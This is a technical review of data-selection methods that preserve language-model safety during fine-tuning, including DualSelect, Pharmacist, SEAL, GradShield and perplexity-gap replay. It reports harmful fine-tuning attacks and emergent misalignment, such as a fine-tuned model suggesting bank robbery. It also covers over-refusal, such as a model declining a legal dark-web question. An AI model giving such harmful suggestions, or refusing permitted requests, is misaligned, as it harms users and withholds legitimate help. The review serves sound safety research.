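Selecting examples is worthwhile only if it helps more than other uses of the same computing time. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023) compared ways of sampling old images, giving each roughly the same amount of computation. Methods that needed more computation to choose images, including one that replays those with the highest loss, did significantly worse than uniform sampling because they left less time for training. Losing training time matters less when fine-tuning on a small, fixed dataset, where more training on the task could further erode safety.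 But Chen, Zhang and colleagues matched the amount of task text in their comparisons, not the computing time, so they didn't test what random references could achieve with the extra time.

Absolute measures of safety and over-refusal are easier to interpret than win rates. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training on REDORCA and on clean GSM8K maths problems:

| | Attack success, REDORCA (%) | Over-refusal, REDORCA (%) | Attack success, GSM8K (%) | Over-refusal, GSM8K (%) |
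|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 52.8 | 4.7 | 38.4 | 4.3 |
| Plain safety mixing | 47.2 | 7.9 | 33.6 | 7.2 |
| DualSelect | 15.8 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 5.1 |

DualSelect is safer than plain mixing and less prone to refuse harmless requests. The full method also helps on GSM8K, where the task data contain no attack, and maths accuracy was about the same as with standard fine-tuning. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison of references on GSM8K, so we don't know how much selecting for conflict contributes separately on clean data.

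The over-refusal test is lenient because it uses ordinary, safe instructions rather than harmless requests that sound dangerous, like those in XSTest. The paper's case study suggests that a stricter test might find more over-refusal. When asked where to find the dark web, the DualSelect model declines and offers advice on account security. The paper presents this as the best of three answers, but visiting the dark web is legal in most countries, and general explanations of how to reach it are easy to find.

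### Judges and model size

Most of the safety results depend on automatic judges. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge the same answers, and DualSelect kept the highest average safety score on all three models tested. The judges ranked the competing methods in nearly the same order, so the result is unlikely to come from one judge's bias. However, all three judges used the same instructions, including the definition of unsafe, and no human graded the answers.

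The models were Gemma-3-1B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B, all trained with LoRA. On REDORCA, DualSelect beat the next-best method by 5.1 to 5.8 points on all three models, so the full method's advantage doesn't depend on one model. But the evidence that conflicting references are better than random ones comes only from Llama-3-8B.

Larger or newer models could behave differently. Jin and Ren found that in recent, more capable model families, which examples a model forgets depends on the task in a more complicated way, so a fixed list of fragile examples describes the forgetting less well. If that holds for refusals, choosing references for each task could become more valuable as models improve, but it would also be harder to predict which refusals are at risk.

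## Learning the selection with bilevel optimisation and influence scores

Similarity and gradient conflict are indirect signs that a safety example is worth replaying. A more direct method is to estimate how much training on each example lowers the loss on a held-out validation set of harmful prompts with safe answers. Bilevel selection does this by learning a weight for every example, while influence scores estimate each example's effect separately, but the two calculations are nearly the same.

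In most experiments, these methods select data for a model's original safety training or filter the task data. These experiments provide little direct evidence about replay, but they show how much learned selection can improve on random selection.

### The bilevel problem and its one-step form

Let $L_i$ be the loss on candidate example $i$, $w_i$ its weight, and $L_V$ the validation loss. The bilevel problem is

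$$\min_w\ L_V(\theta^*(w)) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i L_i(\theta).$$

The inner problem is to train a model with a given set of example weights. The outer problem is to adjust those weights so that the trained model does better on the validation set. The weights must add up to a fixed total, since otherwise they could all fall to zero.

An exact solution would require training a new model after every change to the weights. A common shortcut replaces the inner training with a single gradient step from a starting model $\theta_0$:

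$$\theta(w) = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_i w_i\, g_i .$$

Each extra unit of weight on example $i$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g_i$. If $g_V$ is the validation gradient at $\theta(w)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_V}{\partial w_i} = g_V \cdot \frac{\partial \theta}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\, g_V \cdot g_i .$$

An example should therefore get more weight if its gradient points in the same direction as the validation gradient. The measure of alignment is the product $g_h \cdot g_s$ from the first-order formula for replay, with the average gradient over validation prompts replacing $g_h$, the gradient on the unseen harmful prompt $h$.

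Many methods keep the total fixed with a softmax, $w_i = e^{\omega_i} / \sum_j e^{\omega_j}$, and learn the numbers $\omega_i$. The derivative then becomes

$$\frac{\partial L_V}{\partial \omega_i} = -\eta\, w_i \Big(g_V \cdot g_i - \sum_j w_j\, g_V \cdot g_j\Big).$$

Now an example gains weight only if it helps more than the current weighted average. Suppose three refusals have equal weights and inner products of 4, 1 and −1 with the validation gradient. The average is 1.33, so the refusal with an inner product of 1 loses weight, even though training on it would lower the validation loss. Because of the factor $w_i$, a tiny weight also barely changes, so an early mistake can be hard to reverse.

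The one-step form also handles redundancy poorly. Two near-duplicate refusals have almost the same gradient, so they get almost the same score, even though the second adds little once the model has learned the first. Measuring $g_V$ after the step corrects for this only to the extent that one small step changes the validation gradient.

### What curvature adds

Classical influence functions estimate how a fully trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give the standard formula. Applied to a validation loss, it is

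$$I_i = -\, g_V^\top H^{-1} g_i ,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative score predicts that more weight on the example will lower the validation loss. Replacing $H$ with a multiple of the identity matrix gives the one-step derivative, up to a constant. A one-step bilevel update is therefore an influence score with the curvature term dropped.

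The curvature term can change the ranking. For example, a model has two parameters and a validation gradient of $(1, 1)$. Refusal A has gradient $(3, 0)$ and refusal B has $(0, 2)$. Without curvature, A scores 3 and B scores 2, ignoring signs. If the training loss curves ten times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, the inverse Hessian divides A's score by 10, so A scores 0.3 and B ranks higher with 2. Extra weight on A would barely move the first parameter, because moving it would sharply raise the loss on the other training examples.

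The Hessian of a large model is far too big to compute, so Luo and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC. The theory also assumes that training has reached a minimum, but fine-tuning usually stops before then.

First-order scores avoid that assumption. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of leaving one example out of a fine-tuning run is roughly the learning rate $\eta$ times an inner product of gradients, averaged over the parameters the model passes through. The error is of order $n\eta^2$ for $n$ training steps. It grows with $n\eta$ relative to the main term, so the estimate gets worse with longer runs or larger learning rates.

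LESS (Xia et al., 2024) makes first-order scores practical for large datasets. It compresses each example's gradient into a low-dimensional vector and ranks candidates by how similar their vectors are to those of a small target set. A developer could use held-out refusals as the target set.

### Would influence scores find good replay examples?

No published study appears to have ranked a safety pool by influence score and replayed the top examples during fine-tuning. A few studies come close. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) simulates a gradient step on each of 100 refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' pool and 100 harmless Alpaca examples, but uses the results to explain a model's behaviour, not to choose data. *GRAIT* (2025) uses gradient inner products to weight training examples that teach a model to say "I don't know", a different kind of refusal. *Safety at One Shot*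 (2026) uses bilevel selection to pick a single safety example, but uses that example to repair a model after fine-tuning.

The right score for replay is easy to write down. If replayed examples have a total weight of $\lambda$ beside the task data, one step gives

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\Big(g_T + \lambda \sum_i w_i\, g_i\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial L_V(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\lambda\; g_V(\theta') \cdot g_i .$$

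The validation gradient is measured after the task step, when prompts whose refusals the task has damaged have larger gradients than prompts the model still refuses confidently. The score therefore favours examples that protect the damaged refusals. DualSelect's min-max objective instead compares each safety example with the task gradient. This finds the refusals most at risk, but an unusual refusal can be at great risk without teaching the model anything about other harmful prompts.

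Luo and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that influence scores can identify good examples to replay. They studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They scored training examples by their influence on 300 such questions, used the scores to select 2.5% of the training data, and retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Doubling the weight of examples scored as helpful, or deleting those scored as harmful, had unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction, and trying other weights didn't help. Replay also gives more weight to chosen examples, so it may have the same problem.

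But rewriting the answers in the same examples as abstentions made the models abstain more often, and the effect was larger and lasted longer than with randomly chosen examples. The researchers found a similar contrast for safety refusals. Refusal examples in a safety pool already have the desired kind of answer, so replaying influential ones may resemble the rewriting experiment more than the reweighting one.

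*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) is more encouraging. In experiments on models that become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, keeping the examples with high influence scores raised the rate of misalignment, and keeping those with low scores lowered it. Choosing examples by how wrong and assertive their advice was didn't work as well. However, the most influential examples differed between models, so a developer might need to score the pool again for each model. The researchers also couldn't explain what made an example influential.

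Comparisons between LESS and random selection are mixed. In *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025) used both to select task data from REDORCA, the partly unsafe dataset from the DualSelect experiments. With one set of safe validation data, both methods gave a loss of 0.92. With another, LESS gave 0.64 and random selection gave 0.74. In a similar experiment on ordinary instruction data, LESS took 28.75 hours for Llama-3-8B, compared with 10.53 hours for mixing in the validation data.

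### Choosing safety data that survives a harmful step

Pharmacist, the bilevel method that Liu and colleagues compared with low-similarity selection, looks for original safety-training examples that leave a model safe even after an attacker has begun to fine-tune it. Its objective is

$$\min_w\ L_V\big(\theta^*(w) - \alpha \nabla L_H(\theta^*(w))\big).$$

$L_V$ is the loss on 200 harmful prompts with safe answers, and $L_H$ is the loss on the same prompts with harmful answers. The inner problem trains the model on the weighted safety pool, and the term $-\alpha\nabla L_H$ simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning. The example weights are good if the safe answers remain likely after that step.

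Liu and colleagues make two approximations. They replace the inner training with one gradient step from a model already trained on the whole pool for 200 steps, and they reset to this model before each batch. These approximations leave out all effects that depend on longer training, including how examples reinforce or duplicate one another.

The other approximation concerns the simulated attack. Let $v$ be the validation gradient after the harmful step and $H_H$ the Hessian of the harmful loss. The exact one-step derivative is

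$$-\eta\; v^\top (I - \alpha H_H)\, g_i .$$

Computing $H_H$ is expensive, so Liu and colleagues treat it as a constant, which leaves

$$-\eta\,(1-\alpha)\; v \cdot g_i .$$

The missing term measures how training on an example changes the attack. Some safety examples might be valuable because they make harmful answers harder to learn, but the simplified update does not account for this benefit. It only favours examples that lower the loss on safe answers, measured at parameters slightly damaged by the attack. The factor $1-\alpha$ is the same for every example (0.9 at the default $\alpha$ of 0.1), so it does not affect the ranking.

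### How much Pharmacist gains

The main experiment is the retest of low-similarity selection, with Pharmacist choosing the 5,000 BeaverTails examples. After fine-tuning, the models gave harmful answers to 61.6% of test prompts on average, compared with 62.1% for the full pool of 11,604 examples and 65.1% for a random 5,000. The next table adds the other comparisons. Harmful examples make up a tenth of the task data in all but the table's first two rows.

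| Harmful answers (%) | All examples | Random | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, average over attack levels | 62.1 | 65.1 | 61.6 |
| RepNoise-Refusal, average over attack levels | 25.9 | 29.5 | 25.9 |
| Average over three models | 59.0 | 63.5 | 60.0 |
| Average over three tasks | 60.5 | 65.8 | 61.3 |
| With the RepNoise defence | 67.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 |
| With the Booster defence | 61.4 | 65.1 | 63.4 |
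| With the Vaccine defence | 52.0 | 57.3 | 53.8 |
| With the T-Vaccine defence | 54.6 | 52.4 | 51.3 |

The four defences change how a model trains on its safety data to make later attacks less effective. The full pool gave better results than the selection with Booster and Vaccine, and slightly better results on average across models and across tasks. The table supports the claim that Pharmacist can discard more than half the pool with little loss of performance, but not that the discarded examples were harmful.

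Pharmacist beats random selection in every row, usually by 2 to 4 points. Many of these rows reuse the same selected and random sets, so they aren't independent. Four selections are separate: one for each of three models on BeaverTails, and one on RepNoise-Refusal. Their gains over random are fairly consistent, ranging from 2.7 to 4.0 points.

The selection is sensitive to its settings, though. When Liu and colleagues varied $\alpha$, the rate of harmful answers ranged from 61.3% to 66.3%, and three of the six values did worse than random selection, which gave 65.1%. When they varied the inner batch size, the rate ranged from 58.7% to 66.2%. The main results use $\alpha = 0.1$, the best of the six values, so part of the gain may come from a lucky choice of $\alpha$.

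The results for large $\alpha$ are odd given the published update. Setting $\alpha = 1$ makes the derivative exactly zero, so the selector should learn nothing, and $\alpha = 5$ reverses the derivative's sign, so the selector should favour the worst examples. Yet $\alpha = 1$ gave 63.9%, the second-best result of the six, and $\alpha = 5$ was only 1.2 points worse than random selection. If the code follows the formula, much of the variation between selections has little to do with the validation gradient.

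In Pharmacist, 5,000 selected examples match the full pool of 11,604, a ratio of about 2.3. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, a selected example was worth about 1.3 random ones. Pharmacist's ratio is high mainly because extra data did so little. Going from 5,000 random examples to the whole pool lowered harmful answers by only 3 points. Switching to the cleaner RepNoise-Refusal pool made far more difference.

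Selection took 3.87 hours, longer than the 3.01 hours needed to train on all the examples. Training on the selected examples took 1.29 hours, which saves 1.72 hours per model, so the total time saved exceeds the selection time once three models have been trained. Training on 5,000 random examples saves the same training time from the first model. Pharmacist therefore makes sense for a company that aligns many models on one pool, provided that a selection made for one model also suits the others. Liu and colleagues recommend reusing a selection across models, but they made a separate one for each model they tested.

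### Selecting the task data instead

Other methods keep the safety data fixed and use it to decide which task examples to train on. The bilevel problem has the same form, but the weights now apply to the customer's data, and the safety data provides the validation loss.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, introduced this approach to safe fine-tuning. They avoid differentiating through the inner training by turning the two problems into one:

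$$\min_{w,\theta}\ (1-\gamma)\, L_S(\theta) + \gamma\Big(\sum_i w_i L_i(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} \sum_i w_i L_i(\theta')\Big).$$

$L_S$ is the safety loss and $L_i$ is the loss on task example $i$. The bracket measures how far the model is from the best fit to the weighted task data. Increasing $\gamma$ during training pushes the model closer to solving the inner problem.

SEAL trains two copies of the model, one on the safety data and the weighted task data, and the other on the weighted task data alone. If a task example has a loss of 2.0 in the first copy and 1.2 in the second, fitting the safety data has made it harder to learn. The example probably conflicts with safety, so SEAL lowers its weight. After training the weights, Shen and colleagues fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the highest-ranked examples. Compared with random selection, this raised the win rate by 8.5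 percentage points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 9.7 on Merlinite-7B.

One variant saves memory by omitting the second copy, on the assumption that a large model could fit all the task data perfectly. An example's loss in the remaining copy then determines how quickly its weight falls. A difficult maths problem can have as high a loss as a harmful answer, so the weights separate difficult examples from harmful ones less clearly.

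Later methods try to improve the signal used to select data. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) schedules the task data using the difference in loss between benign and harmful examples on a model trained with alignment data. It avoids influence functions because they take a lot of compute and assume that the customer's data resembles the safety data. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) compares whole distributions of data instead of scoring examples one by one. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* selects individual tokens, so it can keep the useful parts of a partly harmful answer.

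### A remedy for concentrated weights

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that SEAL can concentrate its weight on a few examples. On REDORCA, 5% of the examples received 42% of the total weight. The rest had weights close to zero, and because the softmax derivative is proportional to the weight, training barely changed their order. This is a serious problem for a method that keeps 80% of the data, because the cut-off falls among the poorly ranked examples.

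Their remedy adds a penalty to the outer objective:

$$\lambda_E \sum_i p_i \log p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is example $i$'s share of the total weight and $\lambda_E$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is lowest when all shares are equal, so the penalty spreads the weight out. With it, the top 5% of examples received 13% of the weight. The extra cost is negligible because the calculation uses only the weights and not the language model.

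Shi and colleagues tested the method on medical conversations. The candidate pool had 25,000 answers, of which 20,000 had been rewritten by an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to make them safer. The other 5,000 were original answers with a high risk of harming patients. The safety data were another 25,000 rewritten answers, checked by clinicians. Each selection method kept 20,000 candidates, so a perfect one would have removed only the 5,000 risky answers. The score is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 rated safe on a set of 466 patient questions.

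| Safe answers (%) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 candidates | 57.3 | 79.8 |
| Random | 62.9 | 81.8 |
| LESS | 63.1 | 82.0 |
| SEAL | 64.7 | 82.6 |
| With the entropy penalty | 69.3 | 85.6 |

The new method beat random selection by 6.4 points on Llama and 3.9 on Qwen, while LESS beat it by 0.2 on both. But the random set scored 5.6 points higher than the full pool on Llama, though both had about the same proportion of risky answers. Shorter training may have done less damage, or the difference may be noise. With 466 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the researchers used only one random seed. The ranking is plausible because it is the same on both models, but the sizes of the gains are uncertain.

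In a second experiment, which is closer to replay, Shi and colleagues combined the checked answers with the 20,000 selected ones and mixed them with 50,000 unscreened medical conversations, keeping the number of training steps fixed. Llama answered safely 38.0% of the time with no safety data, 55.6% when safety data made up half of the training data, and 74.7% when it made up all of it. Medical ability was highest with the even mixture. The amount of safety data mattered far more than the selection method had in the previous experiment. The researchers didn't test randomly selected answers in the mixture, so the benefit of using bilevel selection in this setting is unknown.

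### Filtering by gradient

GradShield uses an influence score to decide which task examples to remove. Hu and colleagues measure safety by how much more likely a model is to begin its response to a harmful prompt with a refusal ("I") than with compliance ("Sure"). Each task example's score is the inner product between its update and the gradient of this measure, computed using only the original model and a single harmful prompt. A high score means training on the example should push the model towards "Sure".

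The filter runs only if a model fine-tuned on all the data fails a safety test. It sets a threshold from the distribution of scores, retrains, and adjusts the threshold if the new model is still unsafe or has become less useful. The attack success rate stayed below 6% in all the main experiments, which is good evidence that one-step scores can find harmful task examples. But ranking refusals within a safety pool is harder, because two refusals usually differ much less than a harmful answer and a benign one.

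Gradient size can be informative even without any safety data. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) describes self-influence, the effect of an example on its own loss. To first order this is $\eta\lVert g_i\rVert^2$, so examples with the largest gradients change the model most. The paper uses such scores to find harmless examples that damage safety when a model is fine-tuned on them.

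*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* uses this the other way round. From each batch, it keeps the fifth of the examples whose gradient lengths are closest to the median. The researchers fine-tuned three models on four harmless tasks in sequence and averaged attack success over the stages:

| Attack success (%) | All task data | Random selection | Medium gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
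| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 |

The examples with the largest gradients had short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for medium gradients and 201.7 for small ones. Their content was not suspicious. An aligned model tends to give long answers, so training it to reply with a single word requires a large change. Rewriting such answers in the model's usual style might protect safety without discarding the examples, though the paper doesn't test this.

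Keeping the smallest gradients was even safer, with attack success of 3.0% to 13.3%, but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Computing the gradients added 51% overhead to training. The experiments didn't include a replay baseline, so they don't show whether replaying a few hundred refusals would have protected the models with less overhead.

### When filtering can replace replay

Removing harmful task data and adding safety data can have the same effect on a future harmful prompt $h$. Suppose that a share $b$ of the task data is harmful, with average gradient $g_u$, and the rest is clean, with average gradient $g_c$. To first order,

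$$\Delta L_h \approx -\eta\big[(1-b)\, g_h \cdot g_c + b\, g_h \cdot g_u + \lambda\, g_h \cdot g_s\big].$$

If $b = 0.1$, $g_h \cdot g_c = -0.05$, $g_h \cdot g_u = -2$ and $g_h \cdot g_s = 2$, the clean data contributes −0.045 and the harmful data −0.2. Replay cancels both if $\lambda$ is about 0.12, or 12 refusals for every 100 task examples. A perfect filter removes the harmful data and leaves −0.05, which replay can cancel with $\lambda = 0.025$. Filtering therefore reduces the replay needed by about four fifths in this example.

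Filtering the task data and replaying safety examples are close substitutes when harmful examples cause most of the damage and the safety pool covers the same harms. Filtering is better if the pool has no refusals of requests like those in the attack, because $g_h \cdot g_s$ is then small, and replay is better if the filter can't detect the attack. If the task data has no harmful examples, a filter for harmful content has nothing to remove, so only replay or a filter for disruptive examples can help.

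Xiao and colleagues prove a related result. Let $r$ be the weight on the task data when a developer mixes it with safe validation data. Bilevel selection gives a lower validation loss than mixing whenever

$$r > \frac{\Delta_T}{\Delta_S + \Delta_T} .$$

Here $\Delta_T$ is the extra safety loss of the safest model among those that best fit the task data, and $\Delta_S$ is the remaining task loss of the model that best fits the task data among the safest ones. With $\Delta_T = 0.2$ and $\Delta_S = 0.8$, the threshold is 0.2. Replay typically gives the task data a weight of 0.95 or more, which would be far above that threshold.

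The theorem doesn't show that filtering beats replay in practice. It assumes that a model could fit all the task data perfectly and that some of the data conflicts with safety. It also assumes that the bilevel solution is the model with the lowest validation loss among all those that fit the selected data equally well. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such selection step. Forgetting happens because many models can fit a harmless task without keeping their refusals, and replay steers training towards the models that keep them.

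The experiments suggest a smaller difference. On REDORCA, mixing in safe data at half the weight lowered the validation loss from 0.94 to 0.88, and bilevel selection lowered it to 0.85. With the other set of safe data, mixing lowered the loss from 0.71 to 0.58, and bilevel selection lowered it to 0.53. Mixing achieved about 70% of the improvement from bilevel selection, although it used much more safety data than a usual replay budget allows. The bilevel updates also train on the safe data, so this comparison measures what task weights add to mixing, not what filtering does alone. In the DualSelect experiments, filtering and conflicting references worked about equally well alone and better together, which suggests their effects overlap only partly.

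A developer can also rewrite harmful task examples. In the numerical example, replacing each harmful answer with a refusal would change its contribution from −0.2 to about +0.2, removing the attack and adding matching safety data. Xiao and colleagues tested a version of this in which, during training, the model writes new answers to the 10% of questions with the lowest weights. The validation losses fell further, from 0.85 to 0.82 and from 0.53 to 0.43. They measured safety only by these losses, so the effect on attack success and over-refusal is unknown.

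## Choosing examples on which aligned and misaligned models disagree

Narrow training can make a model broadly misaligned, which researchers call emergent misalignment. OpenAI gives the example of a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice. When a user who needed money asked for ten quick ideas, the fine-tuned model's first suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. The original model suggested freelancing and selling valuables. The request is harmless, so the model should answer it well rather than refuse. The natural examples to replay are therefore ordinary instructions with good answers.

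One research team compared five kinds of defence against emergent misalignment, including a method called Interleaving++. This method selects examples whose answers have a high probability under an aligned model and a low probability under a misaligned one.

### The perplexity gap

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For an answer $y$ with $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}_\theta(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

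A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

Suppose an answer has four tokens. The aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, whose product is 0.16, and the misaligned model gives them 0.4, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.4, whose product is 0.016. The two perplexities are

$$0.16^{-1/4} \approx 1.58 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.016^{-1/4} \approx 2.81,$$

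so the gap is 1.23. On a logarithmic scale it is 0.58, which is the difference between the two models' average losses per token.

A second answer, with perplexities of 12 and 13, has a logarithmic gap of only 0.08 because it is almost equally hard for both models to predict. High-loss selection would favour it over the first, even though this answer provides little information about what separates good behaviour from bad.

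If the misaligned model is the aligned model after further training on bad data, the gap in log perplexity is how much that training raised the loss on the example. Maximally interfered retrieval estimates the same kind of damage from a single trial step. The perplexity gap measures it over a whole training run, which avoids the weakness that Jin and Ren found in one-step gradient scores. However, using the gap to choose examples assumes that the customer's data will cause damage similar to what the bad data caused.

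The researchers tested three main variants:

- **Interleaving** mixes in general instruction data without selecting it.
- **Interleaving+** ranks the candidates by perplexity gap and adds those with the largest gaps.
- **Interleaving++** does the same but removes refusals, which it finds by matching keywords.

Bad training probably makes refusals less likely, which would give them large gaps. Without the refusal filter, ranking by gap could fill the replay set with refusals, even though the aim is to preserve good answers to harmless questions.

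### Models, data and measures

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with a form of LoRA. They used four datasets of 6,000 bad examples each and held out a tenth of each for testing. One dataset contains insecure code, and the other three contain harmless questions about law, medicine or security with subtly harmful answers, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote. The main replay budget was 5% of the task data, or about 270 examples.

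The test for general misalignment consisted of eight open-ended questions, each asked in three formats. GPT-4o mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence.

They also used 30 held-out questions per dataset to test whether the model had learned the narrow behaviour in its training data. Here a higher rate of bad answers counts as success. This is an odd goal but a useful stress test, because a company that offers fine-tuning wants its safeguards to stop the broad side effect without blocking what the customer's data teaches.

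### More data, less misalignment

These are the results for the 7B model, averaged over the four datasets. Without replay, 18.8% of answers were misaligned and 18.1% were incoherent.

| Added data | Unselected: misaligned / incoherent (%) | Largest gaps: misaligned / incoherent (%) | Largest gaps, no refusals: misaligned / incoherent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 / 12.1 | 11.1 / 13.6 | 9.6 / 11.9 |
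| 5% | 2.2 / 18.5 | 2.3 / 17.0 | 1.0 / 13.4 |
| 20% | 1.2 / 29.6 | 0.5 / 16.5 | 0.5 / 12.8 |
| 50% | 0.4 / 26.4 | 0.2 / 16.8 | 0.2 / 13.4 |

More unselected data steadily reduced misalignment but made many more answers incoherent. Part of the drop in misalignment could be an artefact, because an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned, but that part is small. Among coherent answers alone, the misalignment rate still fell from about 23% without replay to about 2% with 20% unselected data.

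Both effects probably occur because every ordinary example trains the model back towards good answers, but also towards the writer's style. If the original model assigns a low probability to that style, training has to change the model in ways unrelated to alignment. Selection by perplexity gap avoids much of this extra change because it favours answers to which the aligned model already assigns a high probability. Replaying the original model's own answers also kept incoherence down, which is consistent with this explanation, but the researchers didn't test the explanation directly.

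With 5% added data, Interleaving++ cut misalignment by an average of 94%, compared with 87% for unselected data. Matching its 1.0% misalignment rate would take about 30% unselected data, by linear interpolation, so each selected example reduced misalignment as much as about six unselected ones, compared with 1.3 in Pham and colleagues' experiments. With 1% added data, selection made almost no difference.

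### A smaller advantage on the larger model

The benefit is uneven, which the averages don't show. This table shows the percentage of misaligned answers with 5% added data. In the last column, the added data consists of answers written by the original Qwen model, which the researchers call on-policy interleaving.

| Misaligned answers (%) | No replay | Unselected | Largest gaps | Largest gaps, no refusals | Model's own answers |
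|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, code | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 7B, legal | 25.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 7B, medical | 19.8 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 7B, security | 26.3 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 32B, code | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 32B, legal | 40.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 32B, medical | 35.4 | 11.3 | 16.7 | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| 32B, security | 40.8 | 5.3 | 14.4 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

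On the 7B model, Interleaving++ beat unselected data on all four datasets. On the 32B model, it did better on two and worse on two, and 5% selected data did about as well as 8% unselected data. With unselected data, about 7% of the 32B model's answers were incoherent whether the budget was 5%, 20% or 50%. With selected data, this problem disappeared. Every score comes from a single training run, so small differences such as 5.3% against 5.7% are not meaningful.

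On the 7B model, ranking by perplexity gap without removing refusals was no better than using unselected data, and on the 32B model it was much worse for legal, medical and security advice. Removing the refusals more than halved average misalignment on both models. The researchers don't report results for unselected data with the refusals removed, so the filter may account for much of the improvement that they attribute to the perplexity gap.

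Pham and colleagues found the opposite, that refusals were the best examples to replay. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different behavior. Learning to refuse harmful requests helps a model do well on harmful prompts, but refusing is the wrong response when a bored user asks for something to do.

### What the other defences add to the comparison

The strongest alternative was preventive steering with persona vectors. It pushes the model's hidden states in an "evil" direction during training, so that training shifts the parameters less in that direction. On the 7B model this cut general misalignment by 97% and left answers more coherent than Interleaving++ did. But it also stopped the model from learning much of the narrow task. The rate of bad answers to held-out legal questions was 3.9% with steering, 21.7% with Interleaving++ and 22.7% with no defence.

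Another defence penalises changes in the model's output probabilities. It reduced misalignment by about 90% on each of the four datasets, but it left the 7B model unable to learn arithmetic in which symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings. Interleaving++ didn't impede learning on this task, and it barely affected question answering in Faroese, where the model scored 40.3%, compared with 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

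These comparisons are good evidence for replaying safety examples, but not for selecting them. With unselected data, the model learned the narrow behaviour and the harmless tasks about equally well.

### Finding a misaligned model

Computing the gap requires a misaligned model. A company would have to train one deliberately, keep it secure, and hope that it resembles the model that fine-tuning on a customer's data might produce.

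The researchers tested whether the resemblance has to be close. For the insecure-code dataset, they scored candidates with models that had learned bad medical, legal and security advice. The selected examples still reduced misalignment from 4.0% to 0.3% on the 7B model. This is encouraging because code looks very different from advice. However, insecure code caused the least misalignment of the four datasets, and unselected data also lowered the rate, to 0.6%.

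Selecting examples this way takes little compute. In the researchers' example, a company scores 10,000 candidates with one aligned and three misaligned 7B models, which takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, and then reuses the selection for 100 fine-tuning runs that take 80 GPU-hours in total. The scoring figure excludes training the three misaligned models. At 0.8 GPU-hours each, that would add 2.4 GPU-hours, which is more than the scoring takes but only 3% of the fine-tuning compute.

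On-policy interleaving does not require a misaligned model because it uses only the original model's answers. At a 5% budget, it prevented about as much misalignment as unselected data did and produced more coherent answers, especially on the 32B model, where under 2% were incoherent. In the main results for the 7B model, the on-policy scores match the ones the researchers report elsewhere for a 20% budget, so that comparison overstates how well the method worked at 5%.

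*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* identifies a different substitute, a region in a model's internal activations that predicts whether replaying a dataset will prevent misalignment. Replaying harmless data rewritten to fall within this region substantially reduced misalignment in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. If the region is similar across models, a developer could check a replay set without training a harmful model.

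### Why studies disagree about ordinary data

Other experiments have found much weaker effects. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), mixing unrelated chat data into bad financial, medical and sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly, and the topic of the advice mattered far more. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods and concluded that adding alignment data to the training mix wasn't enough. Penalising changes in the model's outputs on that data worked better.

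*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the difference between conflicting results to the test questions. The standard questions are short, and lengthening them substantially changed the measured misalignment on both model sizes. No single property of the replayed data explained the conflict. The Interleaving++ experiments use the standard questions, so their very low misalignment rates may not carry over to longer conversations.

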